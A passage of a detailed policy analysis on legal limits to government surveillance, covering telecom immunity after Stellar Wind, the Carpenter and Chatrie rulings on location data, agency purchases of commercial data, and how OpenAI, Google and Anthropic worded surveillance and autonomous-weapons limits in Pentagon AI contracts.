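The fourth ground was written for Stellar Wind. It covered activity that the president authorized between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007 and that was designed to detect or prevent a terrorist attack on the United States. The company also had to have received a written request from the attorney general, the head of an intelligence agency, or a deputy of either, indicating that the president had authorized the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful".

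Strictly speaking, the company did not have to show anything. The attorney general made the certification, and a judge could reject it only if substantial evidence did not support it. If the attorney general declared that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviewed the papers in private and could not reveal which ground applied. Nobody had to prove that the surveillance was legal, or that the company had honestly and reasonably believed it was.

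The fourth ground also did not specify who must have determined that the program was lawful. The committee had read all the letters and knew that one, covering less than 60 days, relied on the counsel to the president for that determination. It still concluded that the companies had acted in good faith, given what senior officials had told them in the aftermath of the attacks. It took no position on whether the program was legal.

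Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification soon afterwards, and Walker dismissed the suits in 2009. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the immunity in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), which covered 33 cases. The plaintiffs argued that Congress had let the attorney general cancel the law case by case, and that he was a biased judge because he belonged to the administration that had wanted the immunity. The court answered that he was applying a defense Congress had written, that he was certifying facts rather than judging the dispute, and that courts could review what he certified. The plaintiffs had not appealed Walker's finding that the evidence was sufficient, so the court considered only whether the law was constitutional.

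The Ninth Circuit also relied on the fact that customers could still sue the government. It revived one such suit the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. But a district judge dismissed that case in 2019, largely because the plaintiffs could not prove without secret evidence that the NSA had intercepted their communications, and the appeals court agreed in 2021. In a separate case, Walker held the government liable under FISA in 2010, but the appeals court reversed him because Congress had not allowed that kind of damages claim against the United States. In practice, removing the companies as defendants left customers with much less recourse than the 2011 ruling implied.

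### Whether a supplier should be able to trust an official assurance

The case for protecting companies that relied on the letters is strong. The government knew about the threat and the program, while the companies could see only fragments of either. If every general counsel had to judge the president's constitutional powers independently, national surveillance policy would depend on which company was most cautious. It also seems unfair to bankrupt a company for believing the attorney general a few weeks after a major attack. The Senate committee also worried that companies facing lawsuits over their cooperation might refuse lawful requests in future.

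Immunity takes away a company's reason to ask questions. Company C cited its possible liability when it pressed for something better than the standard letter, and Company F stayed out of the program because of concerns about liability. After the December 2005 disclosure, one provider's reluctance to hand over call records without a court order brought a judge into that part of the program, which had run for more than four years without one.

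The companies in these episodes achieved little by asking. Company C got another assurance from the government. The provider that wanted a court order got one, but from a judge who had heard only the government's side. Liability can motivate a company to question an official assurance, but it doesn't give the company the information needed to judge the answer.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recognized that immunity could weaken companies' incentive to insist on proper documents. It wrote that providers have an "unparalleled ability to insist" on these documents before they help, and it called the immunity for the president's program a "one-time response". It said future help would be protected only if it followed the statutory forms. Companies may not believe that, since Congress had just given immunity to those that hadn't waited for the forms.

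In 2008, Congress also required any certification for foreign intelligence that rests on a statute to identify the provision, so a company's lawyers can at least look it up. But the requirement applies only to certificates "based on statutory authority", and the letters after 2001 relied on the president's constitutional powers. A future attorney general who relied on the same powers could apparently still leave the legal basis unexplained.

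### Where the comparison with AI suppliers fails

Phone companies gave the government data and access. They ran the networks, so they knew roughly what the government was taking, and they could in principle stop. Through the renewals, Companies A and B also received 44 letters each, and they could reconsider each time. An AI supplier that signs an "all lawful uses" clause may agree once to uses that nobody has yet proposed. If the model runs on classified systems, the supplier may never learn what the customer did with it. Anthropic, for example, couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

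The phone company in the Nixon cases could say that it had no part in choosing whom to watch. A model that searches millions of records and ranks people for investigation helps determine who is chosen, even if its supplier never sees a name. The supplier might therefore be able to claim ignorance more credibly than a phone company, but it would have a weaker claim to a "limited technical role".

The certificate may not help an AI supplier much. It covers assistance with intercepting communications and conducting electronic surveillance, and analyzing records an agency already holds often involves neither. The people in those records are also usually not the supplier's customers. AT&T's customers could sue under laws that specifically forbid carriers to disclose their communications and records, but someone whose location data an agency bought and analyzed with a model may have no similar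 claim against the model's developer. An AI supplier may therefore need immunity less than the phone companies did, but it also has less reason to ask what "lawful" means before it signs, because it has less to fear from lawsuits.

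## What the law already permits without any reinterpretation

No federal statute generally forbids an agency from buying Americans' location records from a data broker, so a careful government lawyer could approve the purchase after an ordinary reading of the law. By contrast, John Yoo needed an aggressive argument to get around FISA because the statute covered the surveillance in Stellar Wind.

Legality can therefore fail as a limit in two ways. Officials can distort the meaning of a law that covers what they want to do, as they did with FISA and later with the word "relevant". Or the law may not cover the conduct, because nobody who wrote it had that conduct in mind. Publishing secret opinions, or letting judges hear from an opposing lawyer, can expose a misreading. Neither helps much when the law doesn't cover the conduct, so somebody has to write a new rule in a statute or contract.

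It isn't always clear whether the government is stretching a law or doing something no law addresses. Few statutes deal with purchased data, but the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches is broad enough that it might apply, and the Supreme Court has been extending it.

### From *Carpenter* to *Chatrie*

For decades, people had little constitutional protection for records that companies held about them. In cases from 1976 and 1979, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank deposit slips or the phone numbers they dial, because they have given that information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

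In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine, under which police generally don't need a warrant for information people have shared with a company, to phone location records. Police investigating a string of robberies had sought a week of a suspect's location records from a wireless carrier without a warrant. The majority held that obtaining the records was a search, partly because people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. The Court left open whether police could get less than seven days of data without a warrant.

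The Supreme Court closed that gap on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to give them data on every phone within 150 meters around the time of the crime. Google first produced anonymous records for 19 users, which police narrowed to three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, even though the data covered only two hours. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, noted that officers could use such data to see who had attended a political rally. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

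In both cases the government had ordered a company to hand over the data. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that neither decision settled whether an agency may buy the data instead. No court has ruled directly on that question.

Both sides can find support in Kagan's opinion. She wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", which helps an agency that bought the information instead of demanding it. But she also wrote that they conduct a search "when they acquire" it, and that phone users do not share private information with companies in a way that lets it be "freely passed on to the government". Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that police would now need a warrant whenever they got phone location data "from a third party", which would include data they bought. A dissenter has reason to describe a majority's ruling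 broadly, though, and his description doesn't bind other courts.

### Why agencies think they can buy what they can't demand

Agencies read *Carpenter* as applying when the government compels a company to produce records, but not when it buys them, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in January 2021 that it did not think the decision required a warrant for "purchase or use of commercially-available data for intelligence purposes".

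The Fourth Amendment has always restricted the government in ways that it doesn't restrict private buyers. An advertiser who learns that someone attended a rally can't arrest that person or put them on a watchlist. That difference is a reason to make the DIA get a judge's permission to buy records that advertisers and foreign intelligence services can buy without it, though there is a reasonable argument for treating all buyers alike.

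Outside advisers who studied purchased data for ODNI (2022), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, suggested several theories that might support the DIA's position. *Chatrie* affects them differently:

- Some data may fall outside *Carpenter*, so that the third-party doctrine still applies. This is now hard to argue for phone location records, but easier for other kinds of data.
- *Carpenter* may not apply to the "special need" of intelligence work. *Chatrie* concerned a robbery, so the justices had no occasion to reject this.
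- The broker and the phone's owner may share the right to privacy in the data, so the broker can consent to a sale on its own, much as one housemate can let the police into a shared home. Kagan's remark about passing data to the government counts against this theory without settling it.

Critics had challenged the agencies' view well before *Chatrie*. Rahbar (2022) argued in *Laundering Data* that buying location data violates *Carpenter* and evades the Fourth Amendment. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think *Chatrie* strengthens the case against these purchases. Someone whose flashlight app quietly sells their location data has no more chosen to share it than a Google user has, and paying the broker doesn't change that.

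Laperruque and Ringrose still doubt that courts will resolve the issue soon. Agencies buy data in secret, so people rarely learn of purchases they could challenge. Litigation is also slow, and the warrant in *Chatrie* was seven years old when the Supreme Court ruled. Immigration and Customs Enforcement can also argue that the data it buys is linked to advertising IDs, not phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose call this argument "spurious" because buyers can often work out who an advertising ID belongs to.

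According to Tech Policy Press, the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning on how its data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment. As the constitutional question becomes more serious, these purchases are starting to look like another case of the government interpreting the law for itself, rather than a gap in the law.

### What agencies buy and how they classify it

The government usually calls this material "commercially available information", meaning data about people that anyone, including an agency, can buy. Intelligence agencies' rules treat it as "publicly available" information, a category that includes whatever is "available to the public by subscription or purchase", so a broker's file of phone locations is in the same category as a newspaper.

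Under the Pentagon's manual on intelligence activities, staff should collect no more information about US persons than is reasonably necessary, but this rule covers only information that is not publicly available. Staff should also use the least intrusive means of collection, and intelligence agencies tend to regard public sources as unintrusive. ODNI's advisers concluded that agencies are "essentially encouraged" to buy data, although buying data on a whole population may invade privacy more than surveilling one suspect.

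The advisers thought the category was out of date. When President Reagan issued Executive Order 12333 in 1981, people could choose an unlisted phone number and usually keep themselves out of the newspaper, but far fewer can now avoid leaving a trail of location data. Brokers often sell these records without names, but the advisers cited a *New York Times* investigation in which journalists obtained location records from 12 million phones and began identifying people within minutes. The journalists could follow President Trump's movements through the phone of a Secret Service agent. The advisers also found that the intelligence agencies did not fully know what data they were buying.

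US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, and several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that includes some people's browsing histories. In March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the bureau buys location data collected through online advertising (The Washington Times, 2026), a different answer from the one his predecessor gave Congress in 2023. At the 2026 hearing, Senator Wyden also asked the DIA's director whether the agency was still buying Americans' location data. Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans' phone location data* reports that the director did not answer yes or no but said the agency's purchases were consistent with the Constitution.

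Agencies do restrict themselves. The DIA told Congress in 2021 that it kept US location data in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from its lawyers, its compliance office and senior leaders. It had granted permission five times in two and a half years. The DIA adopted this meaningful safeguard while maintaining that it needed no warrant, but it can also relax it. ODNI (2024) introduced stricter requirements across the intelligence agencies for "Sensitive" commercial data. Just Security notes that each agency still decides for itself questions such as whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information.

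Congress could fill the gap with a statute. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2026, would ban purchases of Americans' sensitive data, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026). It was still pending in July. On the day of the *Chatrie* ruling, a privacy advocate told CyberScoop that Congress still needed to make warrantless purchases illegal.

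### What officials mean by "collection" and "surveillance"

Agencies also acquire Americans' information while looking for something else, which officials call incidental collection. If the NSA taps an undersea cable to look for al-Qaeda's messages, the cable may also carry data on millions of Americans. Astral Codex Ten explains that, roughly speaking, the law forbids agencies to seek Americans' data in bulk this way, but lets them keep what they collect incidentally and later search it for a particular American.

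The same reasoning can cover purchases. The military could say it bought the prayer app's data to learn about foreigners. Even if only 1% of the app's 98 million users were Americans, the military would have obtained location records on nearly a million Americans.

In ordinary English, searching a database for one person's messages counts as surveillance of that person. According to Tech Policy Press, the government has long used the word only for the original targeting and collection, so it doesn't count a later search as surveillance. The federal judge in Agron Hasbajrami's case held that such a search needed its own warrant, but her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

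FISA's definition of "electronic surveillance" creates a different gap. It covers particular methods, such as wiretapping, and some parts apply only where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy and police would need a warrant. Buying a database doesn't clearly fit this definition, so the criminal penalties that Yoo had to argue away may not apply.

"Collection" has also had an unusual meaning. In March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. He later said that, to him, collecting meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it, though he eventually admitted that his answer had been wrong. His explanation resembled the Pentagon rules of the time, under which electronic data counted as "collected" only once someone had processed it into intelligible form.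 The Pentagon dropped that definition in 2016. Under its current manual, information counts as collected as soon as a defense intelligence agency receives it.

The newer definition is closer to ordinary usage, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over surveillance. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count its large purchases of Americans' data as mass domestic surveillance. An official can therefore sincerely deny that the department conducts mass domestic surveillance while it holds location records on a great many Americans. A supplier that knew to look could find many of these definitions in published rules, so the denial doesn't depend on a secret opinion.

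### A city of two million

Suppose a defense agency buys location and browsing data on a city's two million residents, then asks an AI model to read each resident's file and rank everyone by how likely they are to join protests.

One person spending ten minutes on each of two million files would need about 333,000 hours, or about 167 years at 2,000 hours a year. At $30 an hour, the agency would pay about $10 million in wages. If each file comes to 5,000 tokens, a language model would have to process ten billion tokens, the word fragments by which suppliers usually price their models. That would cost $10,000 at $1 per million tokens, or $100,000 at $10 per million. The agency can also run many copies of the model at once and repeat the exercise whenever it buys new data.

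During the Vietnam War, the Army's CONUS Intel program used some 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate civil rights and antiwar groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. An AI model could cover 20 times as many people without those agents. Older software could link two databases through a shared name or phone number, but language models have inferred people's political views from text that did not state them, according to studies cited by Just Security.

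The results could be badly wrong. In one study that Just Security cites, five models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by between 20% and 60%. But no general rule makes an analysis illegal because it is inaccurate. If the agency examined only the top 1% of its ranking, it would still examine 20,000 people.

Existing law treats each step differently:

| Step | Position under existing law | Reason |
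|---|---|---|
| Buy the location data | Unclear; agencies treat it as permitted | *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned data that the government had demanded |
| Buy the browsing data | Unclear, with a weaker case against it than for location; agencies treat it as permitted | The Supreme Court has not decided how far the reasoning in *Chatrie* extends to browsing records |
| Link the data to names and keep it | Permitted for an authorized purpose, with limits on records of protected activity | The Privacy Act and the agencies' own guidelines |
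| Rank residents by likelihood of protesting | Forbidden by intelligence guidelines if monitoring protest is the only purpose; otherwise unclear | No general statute covers this kind of analysis |
| Act on the ranking | Forbidden to arrest people on the score alone or punish them for protesting; unclear for closer scrutiny | The Fourth and First Amendments |

Agencies can make these purchases because of a gap, probably unintended, in the privacy statute that government lawyers did not discuss in their 2006 phone records application. The statute restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but leaves them freer to share customer records with private buyers. The restriction doesn't cover a typical data broker, which provides no phone or internet service. An agency can therefore buy from a broker records that it could not simply ask the original company to supply.

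Existing law seems strongest against the ranking. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, agencies generally may not keep records describing how someone exercises First Amendment rights, which include the right to protest. But the act makes exceptions, including one for authorized law enforcement work. A government lawyer might also argue that a score predicts what someone will do rather than describing how they have exercised a right. That argument looks strained if the score relies on past visits to rallies, but the agency's own lawyers would be the first to judge it.

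Intelligence guidelines rule out collection for domestic political purposes. The CIA's version forbids it to collect or keep information about US persons "solely for the purpose of monitoring" activities that the First Amendment protects. Because of the word "solely", this wording doesn't rule out collection that has another purpose as well. Officials can say they want to protect a military base from violent demonstrators, and that purpose may be genuine. A foreign connection can also provide a purpose. Just Security warns that the administration has designated some foreign groups as terrorist organizations in ways that could expose Americans with slight links to them to investigation.

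### Whether existing law covers the worst cases

Amodei said the government was already allowed to buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He was illustrating Anthropic's claim that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", which the US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, similarly told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, that buying data in bulk and analyzing it with AI might amount to mass surveillance "in effect", and that the law did not prohibit it.

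The argument is mainly that legislators had little reason to forbid the government to read two million files when no agency could afford enough people to read them. The Supreme Court recognized the same effect in *Carpenter*, noting that following a suspect for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect that the government wouldn't do it.

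The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and against department policy. His answer has some legal support beyond the government's choice of definitions. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for protesting, whatever software it used to find them. The Supreme Court has also adapted the Fourth Amendment to new technology. In 1983 it let police follow a car with a radio beeper, but warned that "different constitutional principles" might apply to more sweeping methods. It later applied Fourth Amendment protections to GPS trackers, carriers' location records and Google's location data.

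This reply works better for the two ends of the city example than for the steps in between. A court would probably strike down an order that forced a phone company to hand over everyone's movements without a warrant, and it should protect a resident whom the government jails for attending a rally. But Fourth Amendment cases mostly concern how the government obtains information, so an agency that has acquired data lawfully usually faces no new constitutional test when it runs better software on it. The rules against political monitoring depend on officials' purposes, which are hard for an outsider to prove. Judges also adapt slowly, as the 43 years between the beeper case and *Chatrie* show.

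Anthropic's claim is therefore sound if it means that lawmakers did not plan for cheap analysis of data on whole populations. It would be too strong if it meant that existing law leaves such analysis completely unregulated. An agency that followed every current rule in good faith could still build much of the city system if it had an authorized purpose and buying the data remained lawful.

### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

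The law on autonomous weapons has a similar gap. Congress has regulated the use of armed force in general, and the laws of war apply whether a person or a machine selects the target. But the main US rule specifically about autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

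The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Astral Codex Ten reports that the government has called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary between weapons and types of warfare. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's missile defenses may have to react faster than a sailor can approve each shot. But it also lets the institution that wants to use a weapon decide how much human judgment the weapon needs.

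The Pentagon benefits from gaps in surveillance law that Congress could close and from constitutional questions about surveillance that courts could eventually answer. It also writes the main rule on autonomous weapons, so its leaders can change the required level of human judgment without reinterpreting any statute.

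## How contract wording tries to fix the meaning of "lawful"

A supplier can't amend the Fourth Amendment or rewrite Directive 3000.09, but it can ask for a contract with more in it than the word "lawful". If it wants to keep its model from building files on Americans, it has three main ways to write that down:

- A reference-based limit forbids only what some named law or policy forbids: "The customer will not monitor Americans in violation of FISA."
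- A conduct-based limit forbids a described activity whether or not it is lawful: "The customer will not rank Americans by their political views."
- A frozen-law clause ties permitted use to laws and policies as they stood on a given date: "The customer will follow FISA as in force on 28 February 2026."

A reference-based limit doesn't restrict the government beyond existing law, but it makes a violation of FISA a breach of contract too, which gives the supplier its own grounds for complaint. The strength of that complaint depends on how sound the supplier's reading of FISA is. The known contracts mix these kinds of limit, sometimes within one sentence, so they are best read phrase by phrase.

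### What OpenAI published on 28 February

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" that prohibit using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI states these conduct-based limits without exceptions, but the contract language further down is much more qualified.

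That language first allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" if the use fits the law, "operational requirements" and established protocols for safety and oversight. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements. The protocols might add a real limit, but OpenAI hasn't identified them.

Under the contract, the model may not independently direct an autonomous weapon "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment. If the Pentagon's leaders decide that a certain weapon can fire without human control, this term no longer bars the model from directing it. The ban on other high-stakes decisions has a similar condition. The contract also prohibits use for domestic law enforcement, except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police,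 and by "other applicable law".

The surveillance term, which is harder to follow, forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". US persons are, broadly, citizens and lawful permanent residents. The authorities are the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives.

A ban on "unconstrained" monitoring prohibits very little. The NSA's phone records program collected records of nearly every call in the country, but its analysts had to start each search from an approved number, so a government lawyer could fairly call the program constrained.

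The term "private information" also leaves out a great deal, because intelligence agencies classify data from brokers as publicly available. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that this first version would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs".

The closing phrase, "as consistent with these authorities", is hard to parse. It could mean that the contract bans only what those authorities ban, or that the parties think the authorities already contain such a ban. On both readings, the supplier has to look outside the contract to find out what is forbidden.

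OpenAI also said the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract makes explicit that "lawful use" doesn't cover it. But the clauses published that day don't contain the phrase "mass surveillance".

### The two sentences added on 2 March

After the backlash, Altman asked Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the contract. They agreed on two more sentences, which the parties had not yet formally signed when Axios reported them. The first prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. This prohibition is to be "consistent with applicable laws", and the sentence again names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA. Because it omits the word "mass", on its face it protects even a single person, and in that respect it is broader than the limit Anthropic wanted.

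Tillipman, the procurement scholar, writes that the opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", might be a condition on the ban or might simply reinforce it. If they are a condition, the Pentagon has promised only to avoid illegal surveillance. She leans towards the first reading because the rest of the agreement also defines its limits through laws that the Pentagon interprets. The best argument against her is that the second new sentence names a practice that agencies consider legal, which the parties had little reason to mention if they meant to forbid only illegal conduct.

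The word "intentionally" raises a different problem because it may leave unplanned surveillance outside a contract's limits. For example, an analyst might ask the model to map a foreign group's contacts and receive profiles of 300 Americans whom nobody set out to monitor. Tillipman warns that compliance may come to depend on how the Pentagon characterizes a task, regardless of what the task produces. Section 702 of FISA leaves a similar gap for incidental collection because its ban on targeting people in the United States also covers only intentional targeting.

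Some qualifier is reasonable, because almost any large dataset includes Americans and no customer would accept a contract that made every accident a breach. But the parties could have chosen a stricter one than "intentionally", which leaves out reckless and negligent use, according to an informal legal opinion shared by the programmer Jeremy Howard. Anthropic had feared this kind of case, in which Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

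The second sentence begins "For the avoidance of doubt, the Department understands this limitation to prohibit". Lawyers normally use "for the avoidance of doubt" to clarify an obligation that already exists, so if the first sentence is read narrowly, this one may be too. "The Department understands" also describes only what one party believes. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, suggested that "This limitation prohibits" would have been stronger. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) collects his comments and those of other lawyers.

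Howard's lawyer thought the phrase might still help in court, because a contract requires a "meeting of the minds" and one side has put its understanding in writing. A Pentagon lawyer who later argued for the opposite meaning would have to explain why the department had signed a contract containing the phrase.

The Pentagon says it understands the limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons or nationals, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is the most valuable wording in the published text. Carson said it goes beyond current law on purchased data. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, also saw a significant improvement on surveillance, but noted that the addition does not address autonomous weapons. If the sentence works as they hope, it puts a conduct-based limit inside an "all lawful uses"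 contract.

Bullock was puzzled that the Pentagon would accept this days after punishing Anthropic for requesting something very similar. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance'". But thezvi, relying partly on private sources, reports that in the last days of the Anthropic talks the Pentagon conceded other points but insisted on analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. If that is right, either the Pentagon gave OpenAI something it had refused Anthropic, or it reads the sentence more narrowly than OpenAI does.

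OpenAI also said that day that the Pentagon had affirmed that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. This limit is easier to apply than any limit on surveillance because it depends on who is using the model rather than what they are doing. But OpenAI described the assurance in its own words and didn't publish a contract clause containing it.

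### Whether the contract freezes the law

In its Q&A, OpenAI describes a frozen-law clause. It says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon's use would have to stay in line with those standards even if the law or the government's policies later changed.

It is hard to find wording in the published contract text that fixes the meaning of "lawful" as of a particular date. The only rule with a version date is Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites as "dtd 25 January 2023". The sentence containing that date requires the Pentagon to verify, validate and test AI in autonomous systems before deploying it. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, so it is most naturally read as following whatever the policy is at the time. Freezing the directive would therefore preserve the testing requirement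 but perhaps nothing else.

The years in the surveillance statutes' names don't limit the reference to the original versions. A reference to FISA of 1978, for example, is understood to include Section 702, which Congress added 30 years later. The sentences of 2 March refer to "applicable laws", which Howard's lawyer called "a moving target".

Tillipman is more cautious. She says that without the full agreement, the public can't assess how the freeze works or how anyone would enforce it. An unpublished clause might do what OpenAI claims. According to thezvi, almost all the legal opinions available by early March rejected OpenAI's claim based on the published wording, though thezvi saw a case for it with respect to Directive 3000.09. The explanation on OpenAI's website shows what the company thought it had signed, but it doesn't commit the Pentagon to the same view.

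A working freeze would help against rules that the customer can rewrite on its own. In June 2026, for example, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, and a supplier with such a freeze in its contract could have held the department to the 2023 version. A freeze would help less against a new interpretation of an old statute.

A drafter could try to freeze the government's interpretations of the law as well as its text. But the supplier might then lock in a secret opinion it has never seen, such as the 2004 opinion on Stellar Wind, which was apparently still active a decade later. To avoid that, the clause would have to freeze only interpretations the government had published by the date of signing.

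### The contract papers released in September

When The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI in March for specific contract language, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements. The news site learned more by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, September 2026) reports that the government released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and on later amendments.

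The papers don't settle what OpenAI's limits mean. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of a 27 February amendment, which covers classified networks. That section could strengthen or weaken the published sentences. None of the released Google or xAI papers has such a section, but this may mean little because the government has not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

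OpenAI denies agreeing to one phrase that appears in a version of its contract. That version, labeled "P00003", obliges the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told Biddle, who reported the phrase for The Intercept, "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it". Evans said the released document was an early Pentagon draft.

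The Pentagon supports OpenAI's account, but a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing in the release is marked as a draft. Hours after the confirmation, once The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard it, and days later said that the document "was not the final version". The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier one contained it.

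In the 27 February version, the government redacted the entire passage under the same heading. No corrected document appears to have come out since. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the phrase.

### Google's reported terms

Google's classified deal of late April is known only from press reports. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the parties agree that the system isn't meant for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons, which includes choosing targets, and that it "should not be used for" either. The sentence ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". Reuters could not verify the wording.

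Unlike OpenAI's first text, this wording names the forbidden activities directly instead of defining them through a statute. It also covers target selection, which OpenAI's published clause on weapons doesn't mention. But its "should" may be only a recommendation, since contract lawyers normally use "shall" for a duty. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

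The condition about human oversight is also ambiguous. It clearly applies to weapons, where a human might approve each strike. It may also apply to surveillance, in which case Google has accepted mass surveillance of Americans as long as a suitable person supervises it. Google's public statement has much the same word order and doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Because the clause covers only "lawful" decisions, Google could in theory still object to an unlawful one, but it would have to show that the government's reading of the law was wrong. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own.

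### Anthropic's two exceptions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare as "two critical exceptions" to "all lawful uses". Both exceptions restrict specific conduct, whether or not it is lawful. Anthropic's reason for wanting this form appears in emails from the court record, reported by The Next Web (2026), in which Amodei objected to the "all lawful uses" standard because US law permits domestic surveillance.

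The exact wording isn't public, and descriptions of the earlier terms differ. In its March order, the court cited "broad restrictions that would have prohibited" the two uses, which suggests that more general language may have covered them. thezvi describes explicit red lines in the contract. According to Tillipman, Anthropic said its Pentagon contracts had never included these activities as use cases. Omitting a use from a list of permitted uses is weaker than expressly banning it, because the customer can argue that a new task falls under one of the listed uses.

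The two sides also argued over single words. Michael wanted the Pentagon to promise "appropriate human oversight" and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought "as appropriate" would let the Pentagon escape the limit. If officials decided an override was inappropriate because an enemy might seize it, they could leave it out without breaking the contract. By the end, the Pentagon was reportedly willing to drop most uses of the phrase. Michael also told Amodei that the military doesn't distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons, so an exception for one kind would have started a new argument about definitions.

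### One secret opinion and eight limits

Suppose all these contracts are in force, and government lawyers then write a secret opinion about the city of two million from the previous section. They conclude that ranking its residents by how likely they are to protest is not "surveillance", because the agency bought the data.

| Term | Kind of limit | Does it still forbid the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
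| "All lawful purposes" | Reference-based | No, unless some other law forbids it and somebody enforces that law |
| OpenAI, 28 February: "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information" | Reference-based | Probably not; agencies already treat bought data as publicly available |
| OpenAI's claim that the law is fixed "as they exist today" | Frozen-law | No, unless it also fixes interpretations |
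| OpenAI, 2 March, first sentence | Depends on "consistent with applicable laws" | Yes if "surveillance" has its ordinary meaning; no if it has the opinion's |
| OpenAI, 2 March, second sentence | Conduct-based, if it adds to the first | Probably, but the Pentagon has an argument |
| OpenAI's exclusion of Pentagon intelligence agencies | Conduct-based, by user | Yes for the Defense Intelligence Agency; not for an ordinary military command |
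| Google's reported terms | Conduct-based in form | Depends on "should" and on what human oversight excuses |
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Conduct-based | Yes, on the ordinary meaning of the words |

The opinion excuses the ranking because the data was for sale, but OpenAI's second sentence of 2 March covers surveillance through "commercially acquired" information. A government lawyer would therefore need another argument, and Carson supplied one while playing what he called an "evil" Pentagon general counsel.

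He began with the contract's reference to FISA, which defines surveillance so narrowly that analyzing purchased records would count only as data analysis. "Tracking" and "monitoring" aren't technical terms, but he argued that both imply watching someone over time, and that tracking also needs a particular target. A single query about who visited a mosque and booked a trip would be neither. By the same logic, scoring every resident once, with no target in mind, would not count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring.

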